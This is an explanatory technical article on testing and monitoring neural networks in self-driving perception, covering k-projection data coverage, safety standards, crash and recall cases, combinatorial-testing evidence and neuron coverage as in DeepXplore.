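# Coverage metrics and activation-pattern monitoring for neural networks in self-driving perception

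## Why a driving network can fail with no fault in its hardware or code

A self-driving car uses neural networks, called perception networks, to turn camera images and lidar scans (distances measured with a laser) into statements about the road scene, such as "a car is forty metres ahead", "the lane bends left" or "someone is on the crossing". Engineers choose a network's structure and collect many examples labelled with the right answers. They then run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the network's numbers until its outputs mostly match those answers, so nobody writes its rules by hand.

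Coverage metrics and activation-pattern monitors come from research that took shape around 2017 on how to find evidence that a driving network is good enough for its operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the driving system has to work. A coverage metric measures how much of that domain, or of the network itself, a set of examples exercises. A monitor runs in the car and compares the network's internal activity on the road with its activity on the training data. The same researchers also use formal proofs that a trained network can never produce a particular unwanted output for any input in a stated range.

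Coverage metrics and activation-pattern monitoring are needed because a perception network can fail even when its hardware and code have no faults. In *nn-dependability-kit*, a paper on an open-source toolbox of that name, Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg (2018) attribute such failures to the way engineers build a network from data. For example, a network that classifies its training data correctly can produce unexpected results for inputs that fall between those examples.

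In an earlier experiment, the same group found to their surprise that a network can suggest risky motions even when its training data contains none. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) studied networks that suggest a motion for a car on a highway, given 84 numbers about its own speed, the vehicles around it and the road. If there is a vehicle on the left, the network should never suggest a large velocity to the left. The researchers checked that the training data contained no such behaviour, trained networks of several sizes on it, and then computed the largest leftward velocity that each could suggest with a vehicle on the left. This was 0.69 and 0.47 metres per second for the two smallest networks, and between 1.7 and 2.1 metres per second for three larger ones.

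### Layers, neurons and data

A neural network is a chain of functions. The first takes the input as a list of numbers (for an image, the brightness values of its pixels) and turns it into another list, the second function works on that list, and so on to the output. Each function in the chain is a layer. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, write a network *f* with *L* layers as

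f(in) = f^L( … f^2( f^1(in) ) … )

Each neuron in a layer produces one number. It multiplies every output of the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, and applies an activation function to the sum. The most important activation function here is ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a neuron has weights 0.5 and −1, the inputs 4 and 1 give a sum of 1, so ReLU outputs 1 and the neuron is "on". The inputs 2 and 3 give a sum of −2, so the output is zero and the neuron is "off". Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed, and the trained network is an ordinary, though very large, mathematical function.

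Engineers usually divide their data into three non-overlapping sets. They use the training set to adjust the network's weights, the validation set to compare versions during development, and the test set to estimate how well the final version performs on examples that played no part in building it. That estimate holds for images like those in the test set. If a team collected all three sets on sunny days, the network could score very well on the test set and still fail in snow.

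Much of the work on monitors focuses on the late layers, those close to the output, because researchers take them to hold high-level features. A neuron in the first layer can respond only to a simple arrangement of pixels, such as an edge. A neuron further on combines the outputs of many earlier neurons, so it can respond to something more complex, perhaps a wheel or the rear of a car. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) also describes less complex features in one layer feeding more complex ones in the next. Another reason to focus on late layers is that the final layer of a typical classifier computes only one weighted sum per class, so whatever separates a car from a pedestrian has to be present, in nearly usable form, in the layer before it.

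This is a working assumption. *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) points out that engineers cannot enforce the meaning of an individual neuron and can only investigate it afterwards, through a kind of reverse engineering. There is also no agreement on which layer to monitor. Cheng and colleagues note in their 2023 tutorial that the published monitoring methods are largely generic and leave that choice open.

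### The running example: which car to follow

Adaptive cruise control keeps a car at a safe distance from the vehicle in front, so it has to identify that vehicle. The pipeline in the toolbox paper by Cheng and colleagues does this with one forward-facing camera and three modules. The first uses the object detector YOLO to put a bounding box (a rectangle) around each vehicle it detects. The second finds the boundaries of the car's own lane. The third is a small neural network that takes both results as input, with a fixed number of slots for boxes, up to ten. It outputs either the number of the slot that holds the vehicle to follow or a special class, "no target vehicle".

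If the camera image shows eight vehicles, slots 9 and 10 are empty, and the small network should never select them. But its output is the class with the highest score, and nothing in correctly written code stops slot 9 from scoring highest on some unusual arrangement of the other eight boxes. The car could then follow the contents of an empty slot even though every module had computed exactly what its weights prescribe. The example is close to practice, since Cheng and colleagues report that a proprietary version of their toolbox helped improve a highway component that Audi developed for level 3 automation, where the system drives and the person at the wheel need not watch the road.

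### What goes wrong in perception

For a single image, the 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues lists four ways in which the output can be wrong:

- The detector misses an object. In the cruise-control pipeline the car ahead then never reaches a slot, and the small network cannot select it.
- The detector outputs a ghost object where there is nothing, and the car may brake for it.
- It assigns the wrong class, such as "car" for a pedestrian.
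- It gives the object the wrong size, and a box that is too small can make a near vehicle seem far away.

The input can also be at fault. The tutorial calls an image "strange" when it does not resemble what the network should expect, for example when it shows random noise instead of a highway.

Misclassification contributed to a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. According to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, a test vehicle of Uber's automated-driving group first detected a woman pushing a bicycle across the road 5.6 seconds before it hit her. The system classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. It tracked her until the impact but never predicted her path correctly. Investigators found no defect in any major mechanical system that could have affected the vehicle's performance. These findings don't establish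 that a neural network caused the death. The NTSB also faulted the operator's long distraction, the company's safety culture and a design that ruled out emergency braking once a crash had become unavoidable, and it did not trace the misclassification to any one component.

Public records of later failures also make it hard to tell whether perception was at fault. In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 of its driverless taxis because their software had repeatedly failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, as CBS News reported in *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo's filing with the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), gives the cause as "failing to recognize the construction zone" and/or wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other freeway hazards. Only the first of these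 would be a perception error, since setting priorities is part of planning. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles that November, after some entered closed freeway lanes and some failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

### Why the car cannot simply check

Software that controls a boiler can compare the pressure gauge's reading, which is the ground truth or close to it, with a limit. A self-driving car has no such gauge for perception. The network itself has to determine whether a pedestrian is on the road, and the car has no independent record of the correct answer during the drive, unlike in development, where a person has labelled each image.

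A network's confidence does not reliably show whether an input resembles its training data. A classifier usually ends in a softmax function, which converts the class scores into positive numbers that add up to one and so look like probabilities. Cheng and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits and then fed them pictures of clothing. Around 4,000 of the 10,000 clothing pictures received a softmax value between 0.95 and 1 for some digit. Softmax has to divide its total among the ten digits, so the output cannot indicate that a picture shows a shirt. The "no target vehicle" class in the cruise-control example does not solve this problem, because it means that the road has no vehicle to follow, not that the input is unfamiliar.

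The remaining checks are indirect. A car can compare the camera's result with that of another sensor, apply domain knowledge (under Newton's laws, a truck does not jump ten metres sideways), or compare successive frames to see whether an object vanishes for no reason. These checks work for any perception software, with or without a neural network. Activation-pattern monitors add a check specific to networks by examining the decision mechanism itself, the neurons. Any check also has to be quick. In the tutorial's example, a perception module handles ten frames a second, so a car travelling at 30 metres per second covers three metres between frames. A monitor that needs many frames to notice a missed object may leave too little distance to brake.

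### What the two safety standards address

Car makers have long worked to ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of a vehicle's electronics. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025), which describes the safety work behind BMW's first level 3 system, explains that the standard covers hazards from incorrect requirements and from faults in hardware and software. The standard assumes that the specified function is safe and deals with deviations from it. If no requirement mentions potholes, engineers following the standard will not analyse what the car does at one. Werling and colleagues see a deeper mismatch between perception systems and the rule that engineers must resolve every error they identify. Suppose the system must detect any pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No current perception system meets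 that requirement with certainty, so enough testing will always reveal a violation.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers hazards from "functional insufficiencies", meaning that the specification is incomplete or that a component does not perform well enough. It excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers. It would apply, for example, to a camera network that misses a pedestrian in low sun while all its electronics are working. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), adapts both standards to machine learning. Werling and colleagues judge that, at level 3 and above, none of the three documents explains how to get from an acceptable risk for the whole vehicle to a performance figure that engineers can verify for one component.

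### Why code coverage does not carry over

ISO 26262 also requires evidence about individual pieces of software, including verification of single units and of their integration (*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, 2026). For ordinary code, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a well-tried way to judge whether such tests are thorough. It applies to the points where a program branches. Every condition in a decision must be true in one test and false in another, and the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. For example, the decision "brake if an object is ahead *and* the gap is closing" needs three tests: both conditions true (brake), only the first true (don't brake), and only the second true (don't brake). The number of tests stays manageable, and each one corresponds to a situation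 that a programmer had in mind.

MC/DC is not a useful measure for neural networks, for reasons that depend on the activation function. Arctangent and tanh are smooth functions that a computer evaluates without any if-then-else, so a network built from them has no branches, and any single image achieves full MC/DC. Cheng and colleagues made this argument for arctangent in 2017, and the 2018 paper on projection coverage repeats it for tanh. With ReLU, every neuron contains a branch, on or off, so the number of possible combinations doubles with each neuron. Forty neurons, a small network by present standards, allow up to 2^40 combinations, about a trillion.

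Read literally, however, MC/DC requires far fewer tests than covering every combination of branches. The branch in a ReLU neuron has one condition, so one input that turns the neuron on and one that turns it off would satisfy the criterion. Forty neurons would therefore need at most 80 tests. The number becomes exponential only when the tester wants to cover the combinations too. That is worth wanting, because the combination of neurons that are on determines which formula the network applies to an image, but it is infeasible, so only the weaker criterion is within reach.

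Researchers have tried to adapt modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) to neural networks. *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks* (2022) describes a version that treats a neuron as the decision and the neurons in the layer before it as the conditions. A test set must show that each condition neuron can independently affect the decision neuron. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka accept this as complementary to their own work but doubt that it brings much direct benefit. They argue that MC/DC is useful in ordinary code because each condition describes a scenario, so covering the conditions amounts to covering the scenarios, but a neuron has no such assigned meaning. They conclude that one should instead divide up the driving situations and count how many the data contains.

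### Evidence in four phases

If no single test criterion is enough, the evidence has to come from the network's whole life cycle. The toolbox paper by Cheng and colleagues assumes that the hardware and software have no faults (ISO 26262 covers such faults) and examines what could still go wrong in each of four phases.

The first phase is data preparation. Someone has to label the images correctly, and the images must cover the situations in which the car will drive. A team violates the second requirement if, for example, it gathers data only in sunny weather for a car that will also drive in snow. The method for this phase is k-projection coverage, which counts combinations of a few driving conditions at a time.

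The average success rate is too coarse a measure during training and validation, so engineers also measure it separately for different operating conditions. They also examine what the network's decisions depend on, for instance by hiding parts of an image and recording how the output changes. A vehicle detector that responds mainly to the road surface might score well and still be useless on a new road.

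The testing phase checks generalisation, which is how the network behaves on inputs it was not trained on. The toolbox offers two methods for this. One adds known disturbances, such as haze or noise, to test images and measures how much performance drops. The other is formal verification, which can determine whether the small cruise-control network ever selects an empty slot, provided that engineers can express this unwanted behaviour as a precise condition on inputs and outputs.

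The last phase is operation, when labels are no longer available. An activation-pattern monitor stores which neurons were on and off for the training images and raises a warning when the network makes a decision on the road with a pattern unlike the stored ones.

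## Measuring whether a data set covers the driving conditions

A team that collects data by driving as many kilometres as possible will record many similar scenes. Another hour of dry motorway in daylight adds thousands of images but almost no variety. For this reason, Cheng and colleagues propose in their toolbox paper that engineers first list the conditions that should vary and then count what the data contains.

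A condition is one attribute of a driving scene with a finite list of values. A scenario is one choice of value for every condition, so every image belongs to exactly one scenario, and many images can share it. The toolbox paper works with five conditions:

| Condition | Values |
|---|---|
| Weather | cloudy, rainy, sunny |
| Time of day | day, night |
| Current lane | inner, outer |
| Curvature | straight, left bend, right bend |
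| Road surface | dry, wet |

These give 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 scenarios. The paper shows six photographs of one place on the A9 motorway near Munich, each from a different scenario, so they cover 6 of 72, or 8.3%.

A team with enough time could still photograph all 72 combinations. But every further condition multiplies the number, and Cheng and colleagues say that real projects easily reach 40 conditions. They therefore require only that the data contain at least one image for every pair of values from different conditions, such as rain at night or a left bend on a wet road. Weather forms 6 + 6 + 9 + 6 = 27 pairs with the other four conditions, and those four form another 30 among themselves, for a total of 57.

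Each photograph has five values and therefore ten pairs. The six photographs contain 60 pairs in total, but many are repeats, so they cover 32 of the 57 possible pairs. The toolbox then suggests photographing a scene with the values cloudy, night, inner lane, right bend and dry surface. Seven of its ten pairs are new, so pair coverage would rise from 32/57 to 39/57, while the share of scenarios covered would rise only from 6/72 to 7/72. Nine well-chosen images are enough to cover every pair, and nine is the minimum because weather and curvature alone form nine pairs and each image can show only one of them.

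The same count works for triples or larger groups. The k-projection coverage of a data set is the share of all possible value combinations of any *k* conditions that the data contains. With *k* = 1 it checks single values, with *k* = 2 pairs, and with *k* equal to the number of conditions it checks complete scenarios. ("Projection" is the geometric term for keeping *k* coordinates of a point and dropping the others.)

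| Conditions | Scenarios | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five above | 72 | 57 | 134 |
| 20 with three values each | 3,486,784,401 | 1,710 | 30,780 |
| 40 with two values each | about 1.1 trillion | 3,120 | 79,040 |

With 20 conditions that each have three possible values, there are 190 ways to choose two conditions and nine value pairs for each choice, which gives 1,710 pairs. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conditions and 27 value combinations for each choice, which gives 30,780 triples. The paper on projection coverage prints 10,260 triples, which is 1,140 times nine. The small example has more triples than scenarios, but covering the triples does not take more images, since each image covers ten of them.

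### Constraints, weights and the formula

Some combinations cannot occur. The toolbox lets the engineer exclude sunny weather at night with the rule

0 ≤ sunny + night ≤ 1

where each word stands for 1 if the scenario has that value and 0 if it does not. This rule takes one pair out of the 57 and twelve scenarios out of the 72. Constraints can also work indirectly. If sunshine excludes night, and another rule allows lit street lamps only at night, then sunshine with lit street lamps is impossible too, although no rule mentions that pair.

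A value's weight is the number of images with that value that the data set should contain. Experts choose the weights according to importance. The weight of a combination is normally the product of its values' weights, so if rain and night each have weight 3, the data set should contain nine images of rain at night. Cheng and colleagues also allow adding the weights or taking the larger one, which would require six or three images.

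With these parts, the coverage of a data set *D* is

cov_k(D) = Σ_S Σ_v min( n(v), w(v) ) / Σ_S Σ_v w(v)

Here *S* runs over all choices of *k* conditions, and *v* over all value combinations of those conditions that the constraints allow. The number of images in *D* with the combination *v* is n(v), and w(v) is the number required by the weights. Because of the minimum, extra images of one combination cannot make up for missing images of another. If all weights are 1, the formula reduces to the share of combinations that occur at least once.

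An example from the same paper shows how quickly weights raise the number of images required. It has six images and three conditions, each with three values of weight 2. Three images share one scenario, two share a second, and one shows a third, and no two scenarios share a value. For *k* = 1, there are nine values that each need two images, so the denominator is 18. Under each condition, the first scenario contributes two images (its third is surplus), the second contributes two, and the third contributes one. Coverage is therefore 15 of 18, or 83%. For *k* = 2, there are 27 pairs of values that each need 2 × 2 = 4 images, so the denominator is 108. No image is surplus now, so all six count for each of the three choices of two conditions, and coverage is 18 of 108, or 17%.

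### How hard it is to count and to fill the gaps

Without constraints, the counting is easy. A program goes through every combination of values for every choice of *k* conditions and compares the number of images with the weights. For a fixed *k*, its running time grows only polynomially with the number of conditions.

Constraints make the denominator harder to compute, because the program has to find out which combinations are possible. For each combination, it must check whether some complete scenario contains it and obeys every rule. This is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed solution is quick to check, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Cheng and colleagues therefore place the computation of k-projection coverage in the class NP. Strictly speaking, NP contains yes-or-no questions and coverage is a number, so their argument shows that a polynomial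 number of satisfiability checks is enough. For pairs of 20 three-valued conditions, that means at most 1,710 checks.

Computing the coverage of complete scenarios is in a harder complexity class. The denominator is the number of scenarios that obey the constraints, so the program has to count the solutions instead of finding one. Cheng and colleagues show that this is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any satisfiability problem.

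A separate task is to fill the gaps with as few new images as possible. This is simple for single values (*k* = 1) without constraints. The algorithm builds a new scenario by picking, for each condition, a value that still has too few images. It repeats this until every value has enough, which happens as soon as the condition with the most missing images is complete, so no smaller set would fill the gaps.

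The task becomes hard for triples, even without constraints. Cheng and colleagues prove that it is NP-hard to decide whether one additional scenario can raise 3-projection coverage from one given value to another. The proof translates a logic puzzle called 3-SAT into a data set. The puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which forbids one assignment of values to three true-or-false variables. Every variable becomes a condition with the values 0 and 1 and a filler value of weight zero, so combinations that contain the filler do not count. Every clause becomes one data point with the forbidden values for its three variables and the filler everywhere else. A new scenario that adds a missing combination for every choice of three conditions must avoid all the forbidden triples, so it solves the puzzle. A fast method for finding such scenarios would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, which nobody knows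 how to do.

This proof relies on the zero weights, so it does not cover the case in which every combination counts. The paper contains no hardness result for pairs.

### How the solver picks the next scenario

In practice, a solver can still find good scenarios. Cheng and colleagues write the search as a 0-1 integer program, in which every variable is 0 or 1, every constraint is a linear inequality, and the solver maximises a sum.

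1. For every value of every condition there is a variable that is 1 if the new scenario has that value. For each condition these variables must add up to 1, so that the scenario gets exactly one weather, one lane and so on.
2. For every combination that still has too few images there is a further variable *y*, which should be 1 exactly when the new scenario contains that combination.
3. An inequality ties *y* to the values. For the pair "night, wet" it is 0 ≤ night + wet − 2y ≤ 1.
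4. The solver maximises the sum of all the *y* variables, which is the number of still-needed combinations that the new scenario supplies.

The inequality in step 3 makes *y* equal 1 only when the scenario is both at night and wet. In that case, night + wet is 2, and the upper limit forces *y* to be 1. If only one condition holds, the sum is 1, and *y* = 1 would make the expression negative, so *y* must be 0. For *k* conditions, the 2 in the inequality becomes *k* and the upper limit becomes *k* − 1. Engineers can add constraints such as the ban on sunny nights to the list of inequalities. When no combination is short of images, coverage is complete and the procedure ends.

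Each run returns the single best scenario to add next. Choosing scenarios this way may not reach full coverage with the fewest scenarios, and the paper leaves a version that returns several at once to future work. It also suggests favouring scenarios with high weights when full coverage can't be reached, since the sum in step 4 treats all missing combinations alike.

### The study in the CARLA simulator

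Cheng and colleagues tried the method on images for a detector of vehicles ahead. They used six conditions: weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy), a straight or curvy lane, one or two lanes, the car's lane, whether there is a vehicle ahead, and whether there is an oncoming vehicle. Pairing the values of different conditions gives 70 combinations. A constraint excludes the impossible one, driving in the second lane of a one-lane road, leaving 69.

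The study started from five randomly captured images. The solver proposed a scenario, and a plug-in for CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, set up the weather, traffic and camera and took a snapshot. The plug-in could also export a map labeling each pixel as road, car and so on, which a generative network turned into a more photorealistic image. After six generated images, the set of eleven reached full 2-projection coverage.

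Counting coverage and then adding images to increase it therefore works, at least on this small scale. The study reported how coverage grew but did not test whether the six added images improved a detector.

### Full coverage without the dangerous combination

Full coverage of pairs can leave out exactly the combination that matters. Take three yes-or-no conditions, night, rain and pedestrian, and these four images:

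| Image | Night | Rain | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | no | no | no |
| 011 | no | yes | yes |
| 101 | yes | no | yes |
| 110 | yes | yes | no |

Any two columns contain all four combinations of yes and no, so 2-projection coverage is 100%. However, the four images show only four of the eight possible scenarios, so coverage for *k* = 3 is 50%. The missing scenarios include a pedestrian at night in the rain and the ordinary case of a pedestrian on a dry day.

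By definition, full coverage for one *k* does not guarantee coverage of combinations of *k* + 1 values, and a larger *k* only moves the gap to larger combinations. An engineer who already knows that pedestrians on rainy nights are dangerous can add that scenario by hand or merge the three conditions into one, but can't do this for triples that nobody thought of.

### Why testers of ordinary software trust small combinations

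Whether covering pairs of conditions is enough depends on how many conditions must combine to cause a failure. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) counted the conditions needed to trigger known failures in ordinary software. For example, if a microwave oven's controller fails only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes, the count is two.

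In 109 medical device recalls with sufficiently detailed records, tests of all pairs of settings could have detected 97% of the reported flaws, and the most complex failure required a combination of four conditions. In an open-source web browser and a web server, one or two conditions triggered more than 70% of the documented failures, and none required more than six. Testing pairs was less effective on the planning software of a NASA spacecraft. It detected over 80% of the bugs that made the planner produce wrong plans or fail to find one, but only about half of those in the planner's engine and interfaces.

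Combinatorial testing builds on these findings and tries to cover all combinations of a few input values with as few tests as possible. If no failure needs more than *t* conditions, covering all combinations of *t* values is about as good as testing everything. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a guide from the US standards institute, warns that covering pairs is not enough. It recommends combinations of four to six values but adds that even these do not guarantee that testers find every defect. With 20 driving conditions that each take one of three values, there are 392,445 combinations of four and about 28 million combinations of six. Each image covers thousands of combinations, so the data set can contain far fewer images than that, but it needs at least 81 to cover all combinations of four and at least 729 to cover all combinations of six.

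There is good reason to doubt that the rule applies to perception networks. Each decision a programmer writes uses only a few variables, so a fault usually depends on only a few. A network mixes all its inputs in every layer, and its errors need not depend on just two or six of the conditions an engineer has listed.

Kuhn and colleagues also note that when a variable has a wide range of values, testers divide the range into classes and assume that if the software works for one value in a class, it works for the others. This is often reasonable for a number in a program, but much less so for "rainy", which includes drizzle and cloudbursts, or for "pedestrian", which includes someone ten metres away under a street lamp and someone fifty metres away in a dark coat. Handling one image correctly is therefore weak evidence that the software can handle the rest of that scenario.

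Higher weights help only partly, because the formula then requires more images but does not require them to differ from one another. For example, nine successive frames of one video would satisfy a weight of nine.

How often a combination occurs also matters in training. Lanus, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue that a network learns from repetition, whereas a fault in ordinary software typically appears every time its triggering inputs do, so one test is enough to reveal it. In a pilot study on one public data set with several classical learning algorithms, they measured what happens when some combinations are much more frequent than others in the training data. The imbalance sometimes lowered performance and sometimes raised it, and adding more data did not always remove the effect. The weights in k-projection coverage make frequency part of the metric, but results like these offer little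 guidance on what the weights should be.

### Does coverage predict errors?

A coverage metric is useful if networks make more errors where coverage is poor. Researchers have tested this mostly with a relative version of the metric, which measures what share of the combinations in one data set is absent from another. For example, it can measure what share of the combinations in a new region never occurred in training. Lanus, Freeman and colleagues (2021) introduced this measure for comparing machine learning data sets.

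Lanus and Freeman (2025) recount in *Combinatorial Testing Applications for Artificial Intelligence Metacognition* that their main illustration used overhead images of aircraft. A classifier trained on images of Southern California did worse on Northern California, but one trained on the north did no worse on the south. The northern images covered 10% more of the southern value pairs than the southern images did of the northern ones. This difference in coverage fits the difference in performance well, but with only one pair of regions, the match could be luck.

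A more detailed test used handwritten digits. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, trained a network on upright digits and tested it on rotated ones. They described each image by four conditions:

- which digit it shows,
- whether that digit has a closed loop,
- how much ink it contains,
- where it falls on a map made by a second network, which places similar images close together.

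They then compared rotated images whose value pairs had all occurred in the training data with images that had at least one new pair.

| Rotation | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy, all pairs seen | Accuracy, some pair new | Share of test pairs new to training | Share of training pairs absent from test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
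| 45° | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 60° | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 75° | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 90° | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

At every angle, the network did much worse on images with a new pair. This is the best evidence here that an unseen combination indicates a difficult image.

But the same table shows that having seen a combination in training guarantees little. At a rotation of 90 degrees, the network misread 79% of the images whose pairs had all occurred in training. Rotation was the real change, but it was not on the list of conditions. Only the position on the map reflected it, and when Cody and colleagues left position out, the correlation between coverage and error disappeared.

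The direction of the comparison also matters. As accuracy fell from 0.95 to 0.17, the share of training pairs absent from the test images rose steadily. The share of test pairs absent from the training data stayed between 0.05 and 0.10, although this is the share a driving team would naturally measure to find out how much on the road is new to the training data.

Cody and Freeman (2023), in *Metric Learning Improves the Ability of Combinatorial Coverage Metrics*, looked for the effect in six non-image data sets on subjects such as wine, rice and breast cancer. They divided each classifier's decisions into correct and incorrect groups and measured the share of training combinations absent from each group. The shares differed in nearly every case, though the size of the difference varied widely between data sets. Cody and Freeman conclude that coverage can be used to predict errors.

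The method they describe has a weakness, however. A small group of samples contains fewer combinations than a large one, whatever the samples are like, and a good classifier's errors form a small group. The wine test set had about 36 samples, so a classifier with 85% accuracy gets about five wrong and thirty right. The five will lack more of the training combinations simply because there are fewer of them. Cody and Freeman also found that the difference grew with accuracy, which is what an effect of group size would produce. These six data sets therefore add less support than one would expect from six.

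Studies conflict on whether coverage helps a team choose which images to collect next. Lanus and Freeman report a study in which a few images from the new domain, chosen because they contained missing combinations, improved a network more than the same number chosen at random. In Cody and colleagues' experiment with digits, further training on only the images with new pairs did not help, and mixing such images into a random sample made the result worse. Sampling more widely from the regions of the map where those images lay did help. For a driving team, this suggests collecting whole stretches of rainy nights, including the unremarkable images, rather than just one picture for each empty cell.

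Lanus and Freeman also describe how to find out which conditions belong on the list. Researchers train a network from scratch on data without one combination, keep everything else the same, and compare its performance on test images with and without that combination. They repeat this for each combination. For aircraft in satellite images, resolution, landscape type and hour of day affected both how many aircraft the network found and how many of its detections were right. The season affected only how many aircraft it found, and the largest viewing angle affected neither. Including the viewing angle on the list would thus mean collecting images that make no difference. The procedure takes a lot of computation because every combination needs a new training run, but the same experiment with a road detector would provide evidence on which driving conditions are worth covering, which experiments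 with digits and aircraft cannot.

### Conditions that nobody listed

A coverage percentage means very little without the list of conditions it was measured against. If "construction zone" is not on the list, a data set with no construction zones can reach 100%. The training data for the software behind Waymo's recalls could have had excellent coverage of weather, light and lanes. Removing a poorly covered condition from the list also raises the percentage.

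*Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) starts from the observation that nobody can list every conceivable driving situation. Car makers already use classification trees, which split a system's inputs into classes and subclasses, much as a list of conditions does. The paper argues that an operational design domain (ODD) is too complex for tree-like structures and calls for more general descriptions.

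A list can be checked against recordings, though. *What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on networks that plan a car's path, describes two metrics by De Gelder and colleagues. The first measures how much of the ODD a set of recorded scenarios covers, which is close in purpose to k-projection coverage. The second measures how much of the recorded driving falls under the catalogue of scenario categories. If 5% of the recordings fit no category, the catalogue is incomplete. Neither metric can detect an event too rare to appear in the recordings.

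Two data sets could cover the same weather, light and lanes but differ in sensor configuration, which a list of road conditions omits. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026), on the design of data sets for urban driving, includes the sensor configuration in a data set's description because it determines what the data can show. A camera mounted at a different height records the same street from another angle, and the paper warns that algorithms trained on passenger-car data may transfer poorly to other viewpoints.

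### Wrong labels and synthetic images

The count also depends on someone having labelled each image with its conditions, which *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues, 2018) states as an assumption of the metric. Labelling mistakes do the most harm where there is the least data. Suppose a set of 10,000 images contains no rainy nights, and only ten images have the wrong weather label. If one of those ten is a night image labelled "rainy", the metric counts the pair as covered. Higher weights offer some protection, because a single wrong label can no longer fill the cell. Teams can also add missing labels from outside services, but *Towards Safer Cities* cautions that these may be less accurate than information from the data set itself.

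Synthetic images raise a similar problem. The generation method assumes that the generator can produce an image matching any requested scenario. Even if it can, the formula counts a simulated rainy night the same as a photographed one, although simulated rain may lack the glare and lens streaks that confuse a real camera. A detector could learn to handle simulated rain and still fail in real rain. Teams can guard against this by computing coverage for real images alone and reporting it beside the combined figure.

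### Coverage and error rates

Coverage ignores how often situations occur, so it needs to be combined with a check of representativeness, which compares the data with the distribution of operating parameters. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026), a paper on aviation, requires data to pass this check before combinations are checked. It argues that data added to correct the distribution changes the mix of combinations and makes an earlier check of them obsolete. Added images never lower k-projection coverage, but checking representativeness first still saves work because the images added at that stage may already fill some of the gaps in coverage.

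Neither check measures how often the network is wrong. K-projection coverage is computed from the data set alone, so its value is the same for an excellent detector and a useless one. Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues suggest multiplying a performance figure by the coverage, so that an accuracy of 95% with coverage of 60% becomes 57%. This penalises low coverage, but the product is not a probability, and it gives neither the accuracy on the road nor a lower limit for it. They also suggest reporting performance separately for each scenario, which is more informative if each scenario has enough test images.

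A detector can pass every test in a set with full coverage and still be unreliable. Suppose the eleven images from the CARLA study were used as a test set, with one object to detect in each. A detector that misses one object in ten, with each miss independent of the others, would have a 31% chance of detecting all eleven objects.

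## Measuring which neurons a test set has activated

An engineer runs the test images through the trained network, records which neurons respond, and treats those that never responded as untested parts of the network. Unlike k-projection coverage, this method doesn't require anyone to list the driving conditions and label every image with them.

In *DeepXplore* (2017), Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced this measure as neuron coverage. For a test set *T* and a threshold *t*, it is

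NC(T) = (number of neurons whose output exceeds t for at least one image in T) / (number of neurons)

With ReLU and a threshold of zero, a neuron counts as covered once a single image has switched it on.

The argument for the measure comes from ordinary software, where a test can reveal a bug in a rarely used branch only by running that branch. Similarly, a ReLU neuron that is off outputs zero, so the weights on its outgoing connections have no effect on the result. If the neuron stays off during the whole test, those weights could be badly wrong without making any test fail. They would first be used when an image on the road switched the neuron on. *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* also argues for coverage-guided testing on the grounds that exercising more of a network's behaviour lowers the chance of undetected bugs.

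Pei and colleagues ran ten random test images through each of three networks that steer a car from camera images. The ten images executed every line of the Python code but activated only 2.5% to 3.9% of the neurons, at a threshold of 0.75. This confirms that code coverage is useless for testing these networks, but it doesn't validate neuron coverage. Their experiment with handwritten digits, on a network of 268 neurons, gives better evidence that newly activated neurons tend to indicate new content. On average, two images of the same digit shared about 74 of their 84 active neurons, while two images of different digits shared only 46.

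### Searching for images that switch on more neurons

DeepXplore is also a method for generating test images. It needs several networks trained for the same task, so that a disagreement between them can reveal an error without a human label. Starting from an image on which all the networks agree, the program changes the pixels step by step to increase

(other networks' confidence in the original answer) − λ₁ · (one chosen network's confidence in it) + λ₂ · (output of one neuron that is still off)

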